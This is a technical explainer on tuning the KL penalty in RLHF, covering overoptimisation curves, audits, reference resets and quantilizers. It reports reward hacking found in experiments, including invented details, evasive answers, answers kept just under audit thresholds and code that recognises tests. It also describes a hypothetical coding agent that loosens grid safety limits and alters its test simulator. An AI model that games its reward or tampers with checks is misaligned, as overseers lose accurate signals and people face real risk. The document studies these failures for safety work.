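The prompts used to test the model matter as much as the judge that scores its responses. In one set of runs, a Llama model's gold reward on general prompts rose after training against a Llama reward model. But on separate simple factual questions, its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%, and it had learned to explain how one might look up the answer instead. A developer who tracked only the average gold reward would have missed the drop.

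The number of prompts limits how finely a developer can compare settings. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) splits the sampling error into a part that shrinks only with more prompts and a part that also shrinks with more answers per prompt. Extra answers therefore cannot make up for too few prompts. With one comparison on each of 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and halving that error takes 1,200 prompts.

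### Estimating the curve before training

With the covariance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a developer can estimate much of the curve from the reference policy's own answers. For n sampled answers to one prompt, the formula becomes a weighted average. Give answer i the weight

wᵢ = exp(proxyᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(proxyⱼ/β).

The estimates for the tilted policy are then

true reward ≈ Σ wᵢ · trueᵢ

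KL ≈ Σ wᵢ · log(n · wᵢ).

Repeating the calculation for many values of β shows how true reward changes with KL divergence, without any training. The paper's definition of the estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, so the version here follows the paper's theorem. The weights depend only on the proxy, which takes little compute to run, so an expensive judge needs to score only a few answers drawn in proportion to the weights. A developer can also compare several candidate reward models this way and keep the one with the highest estimated peak in true reward.

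Under the second formula, the estimated KL divergence can never exceed log n, which is 4.6 nats for 100 answers, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. The method stops working near that ceiling because nearly all the weight rests on one answer. This explains why, in the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, curves from 10 or 100 answers per prompt ended early and underestimated the possible gain. Curves from 1,000 and 10,000 answers were nearly the same over most of the range.

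The experiments compared real training methods with the frontier, the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence, which was estimated from 10,000 answers per prompt. The tasks were giving safe answers to harmful prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter model, and summarising Reddit posts, with a 1-billion-parameter model. The table gives the largest gain in proxy reward within a KL divergence of about 9 nats for safety and 8 nats for summaries. It leaves out two noisy PPO summarisation runs that scored slightly higher.

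| Method | Gain, safety | β of best run | Gain, summaries | β of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.76 | – | 0.387 | – |
| Best-of-n | 2.72 | – | 0.385 | – |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 0.02 | 0.282 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 0.02 | 0.187 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 1.69 | 0.01 | 0.218 | 0.1 |

Best-of-n stays close to the frontier along its whole length, while the three training methods fall 23% to 52% short of the maximum. At the far end, best-of-n matches the frontier partly by construction, because both estimates reduce to the top-scoring answer among about 10,000 draws. The middle of the range is a genuine test of how close best-of-n comes to the frontier.

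Because of this shortfall, a developer cannot copy a β from the estimated curve into a training run and expect the same result. The run will usually end at a different divergence, with a lower reward than the curve predicts. The estimate can still help the developer decide whether the proxy is worth optimising and roughly how many nats of divergence to allow. The developer then needs a short sweep of real runs to find the β that produces that divergence.

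That sweep should vary the learning rate as well as β. For DPO on the safety task, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 at the lowest learning rate cut the gain from 1.69 to 1.33. Raising the learning rate tenfold while keeping β at 0.01 cut the gain from 1.69 to 0.52.

### How much drift the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons stays reliable further from the reference policy, so the best KL budget should grow with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues calculate how fast it should grow. In their model, each possible answer's true reward is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and two things limit how far training can raise the average true reward.

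The first limit is the budget itself, since K nats can raise average true reward by at most σ√(2K). The other is information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no method can know anything about the rest, and the best of N normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Together these give

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct data sets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this bound.

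Once K passes roughly log(pM), further drift cannot help. The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If 5 nats worked best with 10,000 comparisons, 7.3 nats is a sensible place to start with 100,000. For best-of-n with a large n, adding 2.3 nats means drawing about ten times as many answers. Since nobody knows p, the rule gives only the size of the increase, and the starting value still has to come from a measured curve.

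To test the theory, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fits were slightly looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%, when random disagreement reversed about a third of the labels.

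A plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results firmly show only that returns to more data diminish very quickly. With p = 1, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the theoretical ceiling by only 8%. The experiments measured the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurred, so the advice to let K grow like log M rests on the theory. Any expectation of what happens beyond that budget also rests on the theory, but the bound levels off there and does not predict the fall that Gao's team observed.

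### Choosing a point

Noise makes the highest point on a measured curve, the obvious one to choose, look higher than it is. In simulations by Wang, Du and their co-workers, true reward never fell, but comparing the highest of many noisy readings with the end of the run still suggested an average fall of 0.09 standard deviations. Averaging neighbouring readings first reduced this false fall to 0.02. Scoring the chosen setting again on fresh prompts removes the same bias from the estimate of how good it is.

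Setting β too low can also be much worse than setting it too high. In the medical example, true reward peaks at 0.65 when β = 0.7. Doubling β lowers it to 0.56, while halving β lowers it to −0.28. A developer whose estimate of the best β could be off by a factor of two in either direction should therefore choose a value somewhat above the estimate. If true reward fell less steeply below the best β, a smaller margin would be enough.

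HedgeTune, the method that solves for the best n in best-of-n, automates this choice but depends on the same sample of trusted scores.

### Holding a run to its target

One way to reach a chosen divergence is to adjust β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their controller. At 2% per step, a tenfold change in β takes about 116 steps, so a run that starts from a poor value can overshoot badly. Lambert notes that the first PPO paper had a cruder version that doubled or halved β. TRL, an open library for training language models, has since deleted its adaptive controller.

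A KL target in nats doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The β at which the controller settles also shows how much proxy reward the last nat of divergence adds. But the target applies to an average over prompts, so a model can meet it while drifting far from the reference policy on a few of them.

The measured KL divergence can be wrong. Tang and colleagues describe the common practice of stabilising training by clipping the log-ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference policy's before averaging. Clipping reduces noise, but it also changes the quantity being penalised, and more data does not remove that error. Suppose the trained model gives a probability of 1% to an answer that had a probability of e^−20 under the reference policy. The log-ratio is 15.4, so the answer should add 0.15 nats to the divergence, but with clipping at 5 it adds only 0.05. The clipped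 estimate is therefore least accurate for answers that are very unlikely under the reference policy, where the reward model is also least reliable.

Early stopping produced the same curve as a penalty in Gao's experiments. It needs no target, but it requires regular scores from the judge during the run.

### Changing β after training

A developer can also change the effective β once training is over. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the fact that tilted policies with different strengths are all mixtures of the same two models. If training used β, the policy for another strength β′ is proportional to

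π_ref(y)^(1−w) · π_β(y)^w, with w = β/β′.

For a model trained at β = 0.1, w = 0.5 gives the policy for β′ = 0.2, and w = 2 gives the policy for β′ = 0.05. In practice, the method mixes the two models' log-probabilities for each token as it generates the answer. This is an approximation, because rescaling after every token gives a different result from rescaling once over whole answers. It also requires running both models for every answer.

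The main advantage is that a sweep takes less compute, because one trained model can approximate a range of strengths. The paper reports that the method picks out promising values of β for retraining. The method also allows different strengths for different users or tasks, such as a tighter tie for medical questions than for fiction. The formula assumes that the trained model has reached its optimum. Values of w above 1 go beyond anything training produced, so they deserve more checking than values below 1.

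### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep β fixed and periodically replace the frozen reference policy with the current model. In theory the rounds combine as the offline and online stages do, so k rounds at strength β are equivalent to one run at β/k.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the two differ in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. The table shows win rates against reference summaries.

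| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, with resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. The researchers think resets help because late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, training settles into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate, and the next round starts from there. Their gradient penalty uses the same idea and targets flat regions directly. The explanation is also consistent with resets showing no clear benefit for DPO, which has no separate reward model.

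The benefit did not extend to general instructions, where resets scored within half a point of an ordinary KL penalty at the two smaller model sizes and 3.6 points below it at the largest. Resets also require many more training steps.

Resets also weaken the protection the reference policy was meant to give. In the medical example, four rounds at β = 1 produce the same policy as a single round at β = 0.25, with a true reward of −1.64, although each round looks cautious by itself. Anyone using resets should keep the original reference policy and track the total divergence from it.

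### Auditing a share of the training answers

A trusted judge is usually too expensive to score every training answer, but it can score some of them. Wang and colleagues, the team behind *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tried this with a Qwen model and a Qwen proxy. Each training answer had a probability p of being audited. An audited answer received the gold reward in place of the proxy reward, minus a fine:

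reward = gold − F · max(0, proxy − gold − tolerance).

The tolerance allowed for the gaps between proxy and gold that were normal before training. p · F was fixed at 1, so the fine was heavier when audits were rarer. All runs kept a KL penalty with β = 0.005. The table shows how often separate judges preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's.

| Audits | Share of answers planned for audit | Fine F | Win rate |
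|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Gold reward without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted at suspicious answers | 5% | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent mild audits work better than rare severe ones, by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), probably because a few enormous fines dominate the updates and make training erratic. Most of the improvement comes from raising the audit rate from 2% to 5%. Raising it to 20% adds little and takes four times as many audits. More frequent audits also replace the proxy reward with the gold reward more often. At 5%, this replacement without any fine added only 1.4 points, so the fines account for most of the improvement there, but the experiment has no such control at 20%.

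Targeted audits checked an answer when the Qwen proxy scored it well above a Llama proxy. They gave the best win rate, but the two proxies' scores diverged increasingly as the model changed, and the audited share grew from the planned 5% to about 8%. Random audits were about as effective per audit. The model may also have learned to keep its answers just under the threshold for targeted audits. There were 3.7% more answers than expected in that range, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, although the interval for the difference includes zero.

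Two simpler remedies did worse than no audit. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and taking the lower of two proxies' scores lowered it to 61.4%. The lowest-score rule had worked well for Coste's team, so the second result suggests that a small ensemble should be checked before it is relied on.

An audit also makes the judge less independent. Once the gold reward influences training, the model can learn to exploit the gold reward's errors too, so this team reserved other judges for the final comparison.

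### What developers report using

The older reports use small values of β and give little theory for choosing them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, human ratings of InstructGPT were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's researchers chose β in what they call an ad hoc way, aiming for a range of KL divergence that seemed reasonable. They mostly used 0.02, after trying 0.01 and 0.03.

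Recent practice depends on the kind of reward. Developers still commonly use a small fixed penalty with learned rewards, and Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, the public code behind the OLMo models. Many developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with checkable answers.

| Model or project | β | As described by |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.01 to 0.02 | Its developers |
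| Book summaries (2021) | Mostly 0.02 | Its developers |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | Lambert |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 0 | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 0, with no reference policy at all | Lambert |
| TMax, for agents that work in a terminal (2026) | 0 | Lambert, one of its developers |

Ackermann and colleagues likewise list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the 2025 projects that use no penalty with rule-based rewards, but they cite a 2025 Kimi team report that keeps one for stability. That report may describe a different model from the ones Lambert means. Academic work has followed the trend. For example, *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to 0 for rule-based rewards, citing recent practice.

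These values are hard to compare because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. A small β can also allow a lot of drift. At β = 0.005, the models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* ended 112 to 261 nats from their starting point, while Ziegler's team aimed for 6 to 10.

### Why checkable answers make the penalty look unnecessary

Lambert attributes the change to the lower risk of overoptimisation, but developers also want faster learning. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". In TMax, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omitted it.

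The formula for the tilted policy makes that drawback puzzling at first. Suppose a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. The tilted policy then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is e^50 at β = 0.02. Even if the reference policy solves a problem one time in a million, the ideal trained model would solve it almost every time. Its KL divergence from the reference would be only log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

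Real training drifts much further from the reference policy than it needs to, and much of that drift is change in style and method that has little to do with correctness. At 100 nats of drift and β = 0.02, the penalty is 2, twice the reward for a correct answer, so training stops well before that point. The harm that developers see from the penalty probably comes from this unnecessary drift, not from any real conflict between staying close to the reference and being correct.

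For agents that use tools over many turns, drift from the reference policy is now a less pressing problem than drift between the system that generates the answers and the model being trained. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token. In TMax, instability grew once a task ran past 10 turns and was absent below 5. Recent recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two.

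Training on a model's own answers also keeps it fairly close to its starting point, even without a penalty. Lambert cites a study in which the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked KL divergence. In that study, reinforcement learning reached the same performance on a new task with less divergence than fine-tuning on demonstrations did. In another study, on visual navigation, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under changed rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

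### What goes unprotected without it

The first effect of removing the penalty is that answers can become less varied. With right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted policy raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so correct answers keep their relative frequencies. As β shrinks, it approaches the reference policy with the wrong answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is not the only policy that maximises the reward. A model that gives the same correct answer every time scores as well as one that uses ten different methods. In theory, even a tiny penalty would favour the more varied model.

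A checker can also be wrong. Suppose a set of tests accepts both correct programs and programs that merely recognise the tests. If the reference policy writes correct programs 20% of the time and cheats 0.2% of the time, the filtered policy cheats in 1% of its answers. On a harder problem, where the reference policy writes correct programs only 0.1% of the time and still cheats 0.2% of the time, the filtered policy cheats in two-thirds of its answers. Without a penalty, training could settle on cheating in both cases.

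Restoring the penalty would help with the easy problem but do little for the hard one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits how much a policy changes, not the direction of the change. It guarantees that hacking stays rare only when the reference policy rarely hacks and the divergence stays very small. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K nats lets the probability of any behaviour change by at most √(K/2). That bound is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, and at 2 nats it reaches 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out.

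Language-model judges are riskier than fixed rules. Ackermann's team reported that accuracy on school mathematics collapsed to 1.9% when a model was trained against such a judge without a penalty. Even with fixed rules, an unregularised model in their tests got worse at some harder mathematics problems. It improved at every level of difficulty for 250 steps, but by step 1,000 its accuracy had slipped from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group and risen from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. Changes that small in one experiment are weak evidence, but average accuracy would hide the pattern.

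A program that checks only the last line of an answer doesn't measure whether the rest is clear, courteous or honest. A developer who mixes checkable tasks with learned rewards could drop the penalty for the checkable tasks and keep it for the others, since the objective allows β to vary by prompt.

### Signs of a tie that is too tight or too loose

| What to watch | Too tight | Too loose |
|---|---|---|
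| Judge's score | Still rising when KL levels off | Flat or falling while proxy reward rises |
| KL divergence | Stays close to zero | Jumps, or keeps climbing with no gain from the judge |
| What has changed in the answers | Little besides length | Stock formats, invented details, evasions |
| Variety | Much like the reference policy's | Near-identical answers to the same prompt |
| Agreement between reward models | About the same as before training | Getting worse |

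A gap between the gain in proxy reward and the gain in gold reward is often the earliest sign that a model is tied too loosely to its reference policy. In one run by Wang, Du and their co-workers, 7% of the proxy gain was not matched by the gold reward at step 50. By step 600 the figure was 39%, although the gold reward had levelled off without clearly falling. Lambert adds that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

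Which bad habits appear depends on the reward model. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident specifics, and models trained on it invented details about non-existent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% for the starting models. The Llama proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent, so models trained on it listed resources and avoided answering. A developer can look for such habits before training by finding pairs of answers that the judge scores equally but the proxy scores differently. Heavier formatting is a common habit in public models, and it became 15 to 24 percentage points more frequent at the DPO stage in Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

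Length is the least reliable sign, because it can indicate a tie that is too tight or too loose. Rafailov's team found that length explained more of what a model had learned when the tie was tight. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a loosely tied model's answers grew from 218 tokens to 847. Decoding-time mixing is a more direct test. The developer generates answers with w at 0.8, 1 and 1.2 and has the judge compare them. If the judge prefers the answers at 0.8, the tie is too loose, and if it prefers those at 1.2, the tie can be loosened further.

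## The argument for calibrated rather than maximal conservatism

The experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox* gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the field needs calibrated rather than maximal conservatism. A more general argument with five premises supports the same conclusion without relying on that experiment.

1. The proxy reward is informative near the reference policy.
2. Its errors matter more as optimisation goes on.
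3. The reference policy has faults worth correcting.
4. A developer can weigh losses from hacking against gains in fidelity.
5. A developer can find the best point with the measurements available.

If all five hold, the developer should choose an intermediate β, low enough that the model learns from the preferences but high enough that the proxy's errors don't dominate.

"Calibrated" here means tuned to an optimum, as in *Pessimism's Paradox*. In statistics, by contrast, a reward model is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate, so that people choose the favoured answer 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%.

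A developer can have either kind of calibration without the other. Doubling every reward turns a 73% prediction into an 88% one, which makes an accurate reward model overconfident. But doubling β as well leaves the tilted policy unchanged, so β can be well tuned even when the probabilities are inaccurate. Accurate probabilities also don't guarantee a good β. In the medical example, only 0.2% of answer pairs drawn from the reference policy include the fabricated answer, so a reward model could overrate it badly and still do well on a calibration test.

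### The proxy is informative near the reference policy

Loosening the tie to the reference policy a little helps if the proxy and true reward are positively correlated under that policy. Most of the measured curves do rise at first.

But a proxy can be informative on average and nearly useless for a particular prompt. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved on the gain in true reward depends on pM, the number of comparisons times the share of answers relevant to the prompt. If pM is 100, the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations of true reward. If pM is 0.01, the data probably contain no relevant answer, and the ceiling falls to 0.2. With no comparisons it is zero, and the developer might as well keep the reference policy.

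A developer can respond by using a different β for different kinds of prompt, tying the model very closely to the reference policy where the preference data are sparse. This keeps the premise for the prompts where it holds, but the developer must then find several values of β.

### Its errors matter more as optimisation goes on

Without this premise, the best β could be zero. If a proxy's errors are independent of true reward and have light tails, true reward keeps rising as β decreases, and a larger β only reduces fidelity to preferences. The drops in true reward that Gao's and Rafailov's teams measured are the main evidence that preference training often doesn't meet these conditions.

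*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a reason to expect the problem to grow. It distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can fail. The proxy may be noisy, it may be correlated with quality without causing it, the correlation may break down in extreme cases, or another optimiser may deliberately exploit the proxy. Roughly, noise matters first and deliberate exploitation last. Exploitation is particularly hard to observe early because a system's optimisation may have to become powerful before it produces an adversary, so a reassuring curve from a weak model is poor evidence about a strong model.

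Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take this line of thought furthest. They study an agent that scores outcomes with a fixed proxy and knows its environment well enough to choose the best policy for that proxy. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, probably with catastrophic results. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between the performance of these two robots.

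Their main theorem gives the minimum information about true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) · KL( V† ‖ v ).

Here a is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number v is close to zero when optimising an unrelated reward almost always achieves nothing of value. The KL divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a at one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind for a coding agent, and suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

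Their claim that a safe fixed objective cannot be achieved therefore depends on those estimates and on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. People's preferences are much more regular than that. A second theorem allows for a proxy that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

The bound also applies to a proxy whose scores are right on average, meaning that each equals the expected true reward given the proxy. Such scores can still lead to catastrophe because they leave out the evidence that ordinary behaviour is usually safe. Tying the model to ordinary behaviour takes that evidence into account.

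Marklund and colleagues favour an intermediate strength, although they are pessimistic about strong optimisation. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent near the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. They then prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that however few bits the proxy may contain, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than those policies. The result assumes only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others, but it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. A developer's own proxy may have a negative covariance with true reward at the start, in which case even slightly loosening the penalty does harm.

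### The reference policy has faults worth correcting

In the medical example, the reference policy is evasive 60% of the time, and a model tied to it completely would be evasive just as often. Something similar happened in practice with InstructGPT, which people rated poorly when its developers set β to 2.

A defender of maximal conservatism can reply that testers already know the reference policy's faults and can warn users about them, whereas a newly trained model may fail in ways nobody has seen. This is a reasonable argument for tying the model tightly to the reference policy when the known faults are mild. But an evasive answer also harms someone who needs medical advice, and the harm is easy to overlook because the answer contains nothing false.

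If the reference policy has serious faults, tying the model to it as tightly as possible preserves them. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. For language models, they usually come from imitating text and demonstrations. Cohen and colleagues showed that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates.

Suppose the reward model in the medical example correctly scores the fabricated answer at −2. The reference policy gives that answer once in 1,000 replies, and so does any model tied to it completely. Training at β = 1 cuts the rate to about 8 in 100,000, so here the looser tie is safer as well as more useful. A tight tie protects against harmful answers that the reward model scores too highly, but it also makes it harder to remove those that the reward model correctly penalises, and a developer may well face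 both kinds at once.

### A developer can weigh losses from hacking against gains in fidelity

The argument is weakest here, because some losses may be so large that no gain in fidelity makes up for them. In the medical example, slightly loosening the tie to the reference policy moves probability from the evasive answer to the sound and fabricated ones. The sound answer gains about 92 times as much probability as the fabricated one, so loosening helps only if a fabricated answer does less than about 92 times as much harm as a sound answer does good. The table shows how the best β changes with that harm.

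| True reward of the fabricated answer | Reference policy's true reward | Best β | True reward at the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| −10 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| −30 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| −60 | 0.34 | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| −92 | 0.31 | Infinite | 0.31 |

If the fabricated answer is worse than about −92, any loosening lowers expected true reward, so maximal conservatism is best. Advice that kills a patient could easily be that bad. The developer doesn't have to be sure the harm is that large, because expected true reward depends only on the average of the possible harms. A 1% chance that the fabricated answer is worth −10,000 and a 99% chance that it is worth −2 average about −102.

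The threshold depends on how rare the fabricated answer is. If the reference policy gave it once in a million replies, the threshold would be about −92,000. At the original probabilities, the reference policy's expected true reward becomes negative once the fabricated answer is worth less than −399. The developer would then do better to have the model give the evasive answer every time, or to withhold the model. Staying exactly at the reference policy is therefore the best of these options only when the fabricated answer is worth between −92 and −399.

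The developer has to pick a β, and each choice corresponds to some weighting of the two harms, even if the developer refuses to compare them. In the example, β = 1 is the best choice if the fabricated answer is worth −7.6, and an infinite β is the best choice only if it is worth −92 or less. One could object that the harms have no common scale. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some objectives are independent of one another and cannot be reduced to a single measure, and draws on impossibility theorems from ethics. If a patient's life and a clearer answer are like that, no table of this kind is legitimate, which may be a good reason to let more people have a say in the weighting.

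### Other kinds of caution for high stakes

The threshold of −92 applies to a KL penalty. Other restraints can allow some optimisation even when the stakes are higher.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such restraint, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The expected harm from anything the proxy leaves out is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

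In the medical example, a quantilizer with q = 0.4 drops all the evasive answers, which makes the sound and fabricated answers 2.5 times as likely and multiplies the reference policy's true reward by 2.5. True reward is then 0.99 if the fabricated answer is worth −2 and 0.77 if it is worth −92. In the second case, no strength of KL penalty improves on the reference policy's 0.31. The quantilizer beats the reference policy as long as the fabricated answer is worth more than −399. But q needs tuning, just as β does. At q = 0.01, one answer in ten is fabricated, and if that answer is worth −30, true reward is −2.1.

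Quantilizers depend heavily on the trusted distribution, and MIRI reports two situations in which they do badly. The first is when ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad consequences. A quantilizer can make the bad actions 1/q times as likely, which is dangerous even if the good ones used to balance them. The second is repeated decisions, because the 1/q limits for each decision multiply. With q = 0.5, a sequence of 20 decisions can become about a million times as likely as before. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions with an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs are independent. That assumption fails when steps are harmless separately but harmful together.

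*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what the guarantee assumes. It treats true reward as the proxy plus an unmodelled part, which it assumes averages at least −k over people's demonstrations. The best guarantee then depends on how the proxy can be wrong.

| Possible errors in the proxy | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It may overrate actions without limit, but underrates them by a limited amount at most | Quantilizer |
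| It may underrate actions without limit, but overrates them by a limited amount at most | Pure imitation or full optimisation |
| Both without limit | Pure imitation |

The last row gives the formal argument for maximal conservatism. If an action could be arbitrarily better or worse than its score, even the smallest departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad. But the same argument rules out any guarantee for the reference policy, since a fine-tuned model never exactly matches the people it imitates. A developer who followed the theorem therefore could not deploy any language model.

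Carey also compared quantilizers, imitation and full optimisation on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. Full optimisation exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than quantilizers. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, the one task where their guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated ideal ones, so these results are weak evidence against the theory, but they show that an intermediate setting can do worse than plain imitation.

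Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is cautious about how the world works. It keeps many possible models of the world and weights them by how well they explain its experience. At a pessimism level of 95%, it considers the most probable models that together make up just over 95% of the weight, and chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best. It hands a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, when the mentor might achieve much more or when every option has a worst case of zero reward.

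For any event in a broad class, a high enough pessimism level provably makes it very likely that the agent will never cause the event if it has not happened before. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, experience cannot favor the truth over this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps this model among those it considers and avoids the event.

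An agent can be strongly pessimistic about consequences without closely imitating its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. At any pessimism level, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. In the long run, it also does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

However, the agent can run only with very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so the agent could depend on its mentor for a very long time. The guarantee also covers only events that have never happened. If the reference policy in the medical example were the mentor, that policy would eventually give the fabricated answer, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. Cohen and Hutter also cite earlier experiments in which planning for the worst possible case did more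 harm than good.

These proposals apply caution in different places, and the choice matters because uniform restraint has large drawbacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit on how strongly a system optimises when it is in use, because the limit would restrict all of the system's planning and its benefits are unlikely to justify that. It describes the narrower option of training a system only on the results of short stretches of work and having an overseer approve the steps. In experiments with language-model agents, this prevented hacking strategies that take many steps.

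### A developer can find the best point with the measurements available

To choose β, the developer needs a judge of true reward, and the judge can be wrong about the answers that most affect the choice. Suppose the fabricated answer in the medical example has a true reward of −30, but the judge scores it at −2. The developer then chooses β = 0.7. The resulting policy has an expected true reward of −0.22, compared with 0.37 for the reference policy, but the judge's scores show an improvement.

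A capable agent may also tamper with the check. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it changes the simulator. The developer sees fewer power cuts and a perfect test record while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Keeping the simulator out of the agent's reach would stop this trick. Marklund and colleagues point out that a developer can usually patch any one failure after finding it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

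Even an honest and accurate judge evaluates only the tasks it is given, and the best β for one task can be harmful on another. Suppose that on a second task the reference policy gives the fabricated answer 1% of the time and the sound one 39%, with the same rewards as in the original example. The first task's β of 0.7 would lower true reward from 0.37 to 0.06, while a β of 1.8 would raise it to 0.43. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also gives reason to expect such differences, because the useful KL budget grows with log(pM). If answers in the preference data are 100 times less likely to be relevant to the second task, its budget should be about 4.6 nats smaller.

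It would help if a system could adjust its own restraint as it learned. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses quantilizers in tasks with many steps, but the version it studies needs someone to supply the threshold. The paper lists such self-adjustment as an open problem.

The number of answers a developer must check also grows with the stakes. If a judge checks n answers and finds no fabricated ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the expected loss is below 0.05 when a fabricated answer is worth −92, the judge has to check about 5,500 answers and find none. If a fabricated answer is worth −10,000, the judge has to check 600,000. These answers have to come from the trained model, so the developer needs a new sample for every β they consider. For much worse harms, no practical sample is large enough,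 and the developer has to choose β, or decide against deployment, without having measured which β is best.
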